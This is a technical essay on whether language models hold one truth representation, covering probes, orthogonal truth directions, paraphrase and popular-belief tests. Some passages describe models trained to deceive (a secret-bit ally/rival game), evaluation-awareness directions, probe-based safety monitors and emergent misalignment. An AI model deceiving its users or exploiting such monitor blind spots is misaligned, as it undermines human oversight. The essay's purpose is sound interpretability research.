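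Yu and colleagues required their truth vectors to be orthogonal but did not require representational independence, so their cones don't show whether the directions act through separate routes. Steering along one direction while blocking another would help test this. If steering stopped working, the first direction's effect would depend on the second. If it still worked, there would be at least two routes to the answer, but showing that the directions carry different information would still require statements on which their scores disagree. Ying and colleagues found that general and specific truth directions had different steering effects, but the difference could come from parts of the vectors unrelated to truth.

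## What would show that a model has one truth representation

To test whether a model has one truth representation, researchers need a claim that an experiment could contradict. For a given model and layer, the claim could be:

1. One latent variable, T, accounts for the scores of every accurate truth probe, apart from differences in scale, constant shifts and noise.
2. This still holds for statements on which truth differs from what usually goes with it, such as popular belief or the opinion of a speaker in the text.
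3. The model uses T to produce its output.

In symbols, the score of probe i on a statement x is

sᵢ(x) = aᵢT(x) + bᵢ + eᵢ(x)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are constants for that probe and eᵢ is noise. T is the model's own estimate, so it can be wrong, and then all the probes tend to be wrong together. The claim fails if something else about the statement helps to predict the score once T is known. For example, two statements might have the same T, but a probe might score the more popular one higher.

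The word "every" makes this a strong claim. It is false if the model also represents popular belief, because a probe for popular belief can accurately separate true from false ordinary statements. One variable might still account for all the probes that stay accurate where truth and popular belief differ. This weaker claim is enough for a researcher who knows which of those statements are true. But Burns wanted CCS for questions that nobody can answer, where researchers couldn't use accuracy to rule out the popular-belief probe.

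### Why a unique direction is the wrong requirement

Two models can behave identically and still give probes different directions, so the claim that a model has one truth representation does not specify a direction. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider the last layer, where a linear map turns activations into output scores. They prove that if two models give every input the same output scores, an invertible linear map relates their activations, provided that the activations and the output map use all the dimensions. Every probe on one model then has a counterpart on the other that gives each input the same score but usually has different weights.

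Suppose one model stores (h₁, h₂) and another stores (h₁ + h₂, h₂). A probe for h₁ has weights (1, 0) in the first model and (1, −1) in the second. A probe for h₂ has weights (0, 1) in both. The two probes are orthogonal in the first model and 135 degrees apart in the second. Each probe gives the same scores in both models, so the correlation between the two probes' scores is also the same. This makes the correlation a better basis for comparison than the angle.

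Lee and Kondor propose a space that doesn't depend on the coordinates, which they call the probe-visible quotient. It treats two activations as the same point if every probe in a chosen set gives them the same score. If the probes on two models produce the same family of scores, the two quotients are the same space, with only one natural way to match them up. Lee and Kondor used it to transfer safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels for Mistral-7B.

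The dimension of this space is the number of linearly independent scores, which can greatly exceed the number of latent variables. Twenty exact copies of one variable give one dimension, and adding a tiny amount of independent noise to each copy raises that to twenty. Reporting how much of their variance the scores share would be more informative. If twenty scores have equal variance and every pair correlates at ρ, their first principal component accounts for (1 + 19ρ)/20 of the total variance. That is 99% when ρ is 0.99, as in Mennen's example, and 66% when ρ is 0.64, as in the spherical example.

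*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out that identifying variables up to a smaller equivalence class generally requires stronger assumptions, and one exact direction is the smallest class possible.

A direction can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that someone is testing it. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, all with the same task text, and paired them to get 36 directions for each of ten models. Directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 (about 68 degrees) for directions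 from different pairs. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a component shared by all the wordings and nearly all the rest to the particular wordings.

Noël points out that researchers build truth directions in the same way, but Noël's figures may not apply to them. In Noël's design, the task text cancels out, so one task is enough to recover a wording's direction with a cosine of 0.99. The true and false statements in a pair differ in content, so truth directions should depend more on the sample. Noël's results still suggest that Roger's repeated runs, which gave similar directions on the same dataset, are weak evidence of what would happen with a different template.

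Noël also found that surface form alone largely separates the test prompts from the ordinary ones. Most of the truth datasets checked in *How High Is 0.6?* avoid this problem, but the number comparisons are an exception. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements scores 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, because the same two numbers in the same order make one statement true and the other false. The smaller Llama model's probe did little better, so the probe's failure is weak evidence that the model represents the two kinds of truth separately.

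A probe that can use every dimension can beat a single direction even if the model has only one truth variable, because the probe can subtract correlated noise, as in the example from Haufe and colleagues. Comparing the two is therefore another unreliable test. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* makes this comparison for Qwen2.5 1.5B, using the axis along which the true and false versions of a sentence differ most. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the axis had an AUC of 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. The paper concludes from these results that truth takes up more dimensions when the model does not know the facts or when the facts are of many kinds. The difference between the axis and the full probe also depended on punctuation. Over six models, it averaged 0.094 when the sentences ended with a full stop and 0.016 when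 they didn't, because the last token was then the answer word.

### Why a finite test set leaves rivals open

Suppose two probes give the same labels to 1,000 randomly chosen statements. If they disagreed on more than 0.3% of such statements, the chance of finding no disagreement would be under 5%. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the probes agree on at least 99.7% of statements of that kind, but can't infer that they agree on other kinds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of interpretability research, in which explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge on unseen data.

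Some properties other than truth match it on every statement a researcher could label. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of being true and easy to verify online. Researchers have to train and test on settled, checkable facts, and this property is the same as truth on those facts. A larger dataset of the same kind cannot separate the two. Each such property needs its own test, using inputs where it differs from truth.

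*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can fail when two variables it might be detecting match on its training data. A prompt gave a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claimed to be either an ally or a rival and asked for the bit. The model had to give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. The true bit and the required answer are identical in ally conversations, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either. In rival conversations they are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the true bit is exactly 1 minus its AUC for the required answer.

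One of the models, Gemma 2 9B, learned from rewards to deceive the rival in every test conversation. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. They had about twice as many training examples, but their success shows that the true bit was still present in the activations. The ally-trained probes were following either the required answer or the answer the model gave, which were the same.

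Two probes trained only on ally conversations could also differ on rival conversations. Jayabahu tested two probes on one version of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on that version and one on another. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations their AUCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986. Testing on more ally conversations would probably not have revealed the difference.

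The game is artificial, and because the prompt states the bit, the successful probes may only be detecting a copy of the input. Including rival conversations in the training data also rules out only one alternative, that the probes detect the required answer.

### Three hypotheses and seven tests

Three hypotheses could explain a set of accurate orthogonal probes:

- **One shared score.** Every probe reads practically the same quantity, as in Mennen's example, and any mistakes are in that quantity.
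- **One axis with independent noise.** Each probe picks up part of a single truth axis, plus noise of its own, as with the spherical clusters.
- **Several latent variables.** Different probes follow different quantities that usually agree, such as the model's own judgement and popular belief.

The first part of the testable claim is true under the first two hypotheses and false under the last. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for twenty orthogonal probes with 91% accuracy when half the statements are true.

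| Test | One shared score | One axis, independent noise | Several latent variables | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two probes | Near 100% | 84% | 82% to 100% | Only between the first two |
| Share of one probe's errors that another also makes | Near 100% | 9% | 0% to 100% | Only between the first two |
| Accuracy of the summed scores | 91% | Almost 100% | Depends on whether the variables err together | Only between the first two |
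| Disagreements after a paraphrase | Few to begin with | Mostly change, if the noise comes from wording | Mostly stay the same | Partly |
| Inputs that separate truth from popular belief or a speaker's opinion | All probes follow the same one | All follow the same one, with scattered errors | Probes split into groups | Yes, for the rivals tested |
| Labelled probe after ablation of the mean difference | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% | No |
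| Steering along one direction with the other's effect held fixed | Can still work | Still works | Can still work | Not alone |

Nobody seems to have published the first two measurements for a set of accurate, exactly orthogonal truth probes, or tried the ensemble that commenters proposed under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. All three tests need only the twenty probes and their scores on new texts.

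*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) contains a useful template for the ensemble test. One probe predicted whether a language model would judge its own answer correct, and another predicted how reliably the model could retrieve the answer. Their weights had a cosine of 0.007, which the paper interprets as independence. A better test in the same paper used four other measurements, including the reliability of retrieval, to predict whether the model would change its answer, and then added the first probe's score. The AUC rose from 0.919 to 0.958, so the probe contained information that the other measurements lacked.

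The equivalent test for truth probes is to predict the labels from one probe's score and check whether adding a second probe's score improves predictions on new texts. A clear improvement would be evidence against a single shared score, but it could come from independent noise in the two probes as easily as from a second variable. Combining quite different detectors can also improve predictions. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* recommends combining probes with a model's own answers because the two are complementary, but it attributes their differences to separate prediction pathways rather than to hidden knowledge.

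Paraphrases help show whether two probes disagree because of noise or because they track different variables. Suppose the probes disagree on about 164 of 1,000 statements. If each probe's noise is independent and changes with every rewording, only about 13 of those disagreements would recur after a paraphrase with the same probe answering "true". If one probe tracks popular belief and the other tracks truth, nearly all of them should recur, because rewording a claim rarely changes how many people believe it. But noise could also come from a statement's topic, which a paraphrase preserves, so stable disagreements don't prove the probes track two variables.

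Researchers would also need to know how often paraphrasing a claim changes each probe's classification. *Truth-value judgment in language models* measured a similar instability by placing an unrelated or scrambled sentence before a claim. Neither should affect whether the claim is true, but the probes' outputs often changed.

The most informative test uses statements on which truth and its rival differ. For popular belief, the test set needs all four combinations:

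| | Most people believe it | Most people do not |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | Bananas are berries |
| False | People use only 10% of their brains | Paris is in Japan |

Statements on which truth and popular belief disagree can distinguish a truth probe from a popular-belief probe. The test set needs true statements that most people disbelieve as well as common misconceptions, because a probe that called everything false would classify every misconception correctly. The set can be small. On 20 such statements, a truth probe might classify 85% correctly and a popular-belief probe 15%. The standard error of each figure is about 8 points, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

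The harder requirement is that the model must have learned the correct answers. If it has learned a popular misconception instead, a probe for its own judgement and a probe for popular belief will give the same result. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that Qwen2.5 1.5B correctly completed only 32% of 200 facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset. Researchers would therefore have to check what the model has learned before using statements like these.

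They can avoid this problem by training a model to give answers they know are wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) uses models trained to give untrue answers in certain contexts. In the middle layers, probes trained on truthful examples generalised well to untruthful ones. This is compatible with Jayabahu's failures at the last layer, because the ally-trained probes that failed there worked perfectly at some earlier layers. So the number of truth variables that probes can find may differ between layers of the same model.

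In the intervention in the last row of the table, a researcher steers along probe A's direction and resets probe B's score at each later layer to its value without steering. If A's effect survives, B's score does not carry all of it, but both directions may still belong to one variable. With twenty tilted probes around one axis, for example, resetting B's score removes only about 5% of a change along the axis. With noisy copies of one variable, the model may read A's copy separately from B's.

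Comparing which answers change would be more useful. If A represents the model's judgement and B represents popular belief, steering along A should mainly affect answers to "Is this true?" and steering along B those to "Would most people agree?" If A and B both read the same variable, steering along either one should change the two answers in the same ratio.

### An invented set of results

Suppose a researcher finds twenty orthogonal probes, each 91% accurate on 1,000 ordinary statements. On average, two probes agree on 94% of the statements and share 61 of their 90 errors. The sum of all twenty scores is 92% accurate. If the probes had independent noise, two of them would agree on about 84% of the statements and share about 8 errors, and the sum would be almost perfectly accurate. The results therefore rule out independent noise. The averages look much more like a single shared score with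 a little noise.

However, the averages obscure a split between two groups of probes. Two probes from the same group, whether the group of twelve or the group of eight, share about 75 errors, while two from different groups share only 47. When the researcher paraphrases the statements on which the groups disagree, most of the disagreements recur. The model could still have one truth variable, with topic-related noise that happens to affect the two groups differently.

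The researcher then tests the probes on 40 statements where truth and popular belief conflict. All twelve probes in the first group match the truth on about 34 of them, and all eight in the second match popular belief on about 33. The results now favour at least two latent variables. Ablating the mean difference reduces a labelled probe's accuracy to 50%, but this adds no evidence about the number of variables. Steering along the first group's directions mainly changes the model's answers about what is true, and steering along the second group's mainly changes those about what people think, so the model appears to use both variables.

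In this example, the strong claim is false because eight of the twenty initially accurate truth probes track popular belief. The weaker claim still stands because the twelve probes that stayed accurate all label statements alike, although they might differ if tested against another alternative to truth. The twenty directions give only two main labellings, so choosing between them takes one bit instead of Roger's 20.

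The strong claim would also have survived if all twenty probes had followed the truth. If they had all followed popular belief instead, the one variable they shared would not have been truth.

### Standards for calling it belief

Finding that all the probes share one variable leaves open whether that variable is what the model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein, both philosophers, propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

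- **Accuracy.** The answers decoded from it are mostly right on questions where researchers expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** The answers are logically consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- **Uniformity.** The same representation, decoded in the same way, works across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model tends to use the representation as one would use a belief in working out what to output.

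Accuracy and coherence help show whether the variable is truth, but properties other than truth can also satisfy each of them. For coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is the property of being believed by most Westerners.

Testing conjunctions might rule out some of these rivals. Suppose a third of people believe both A and B, a third believe only A, and a third believe only B. Most people then believe A and most believe B, but only a third believe "A and B". Majority opinion can therefore be inconsistent about conjunctions even if it is consistent about every statement and its negation, which is all that CCS requires. This test would not rule out the opinions of one consistent person.

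Uniformity is most relevant to whether the representation is unique, and Herrmann and Levinstein connect it with the search for a single, unified representation of belief. If a direction's sign reversed between subjects, they would count it as two decoding methods, even though the axis is the same. They also want the method to work on subjects outside its training data. A jointly trained probe that adds up ten unrelated truth variables would fail that requirement. But a failure of linear probes does not prove that there are several variables. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a better method might find a uniform representation spread across layers.

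Whether the model uses the variable helps show whether it is the model's own belief or only a quantity that a researcher can read. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes an experiment that moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction and measured the effect on the model's judgement of a related claim. The results suggest that these directions are among the causes of that judgement. This is better evidence of use than probe accuracy, though it does not exclude other causes.

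A model could have two variables that each meet all four standards reasonably well. For example, one might track truth and the other popular belief, which is usually accurate on settled facts, covers every subject, and helps predict what people write. The standards assess one candidate at a time, so showing that a model has only one truth representation also requires comparing candidates on statements where they differ.

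### Repeating an analysis with a second probe

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made part of this comparison in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They studied 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, and wrote statements that varied in whether they are true today and whether the persona would have accepted them. This gives the same four combinations as the table of popular beliefs, but with the opinions of an earlier period instead of today's.

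In Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe scored true statements that the persona would have believed at 0.41 on average. False statements averaged −1.10 if the persona would have believed them and −0.97 if not. The probe therefore followed present-day truth much more closely than the persona's beliefs. Another probe, trained to separate those two kinds of false statement, was 95% accurate, so the activations also contained information related to what the persona would believe. These scores are better evidence that the two probes track different things than the cosine of −0.003 between them, which Sturgeon and colleagues emphasise.

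They then made the models adopt the personas and looked for changes in the truth scores. Training can change a model's activations, so they repeated the analysis with a second probe trained on the altered model. After simple training on in-character answers, the old and new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 at one layer. For the Darwin model, the two probes ranked 14,400 statements almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

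The old and new probes differed much more after a longer procedure called Open Character Training, with an average cosine of 0.40 at a later layer of Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the scores so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true statement is 1. The scores of falsehoods that the persona would have believed rose by 0.20 relative to other falsehoods with the new probe, but by only 0.04 with the old one. When the researchers kept the old direction but recalculated the 0 and 1 points on the trained model, the increase was 0.39. The old probe's low figure was therefore largely due to its scale, which doesn't affect functional equivalence.

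A second effect did depend on the probe. The new probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the persona would have rejected, but the old probe did not confirm this. The models' answers supported the new probe's result, since the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The cosine between the old and new probes did not reliably predict which results would hold up. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, here bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. In Qwen 2.5 14B, this cosine fell to 0.35, lower than after character training in Llama. Yet false statements denying historical atrocities moved towards the true end of the scale with both probes, by 0.41 with the new one and 0.53 with the old one.
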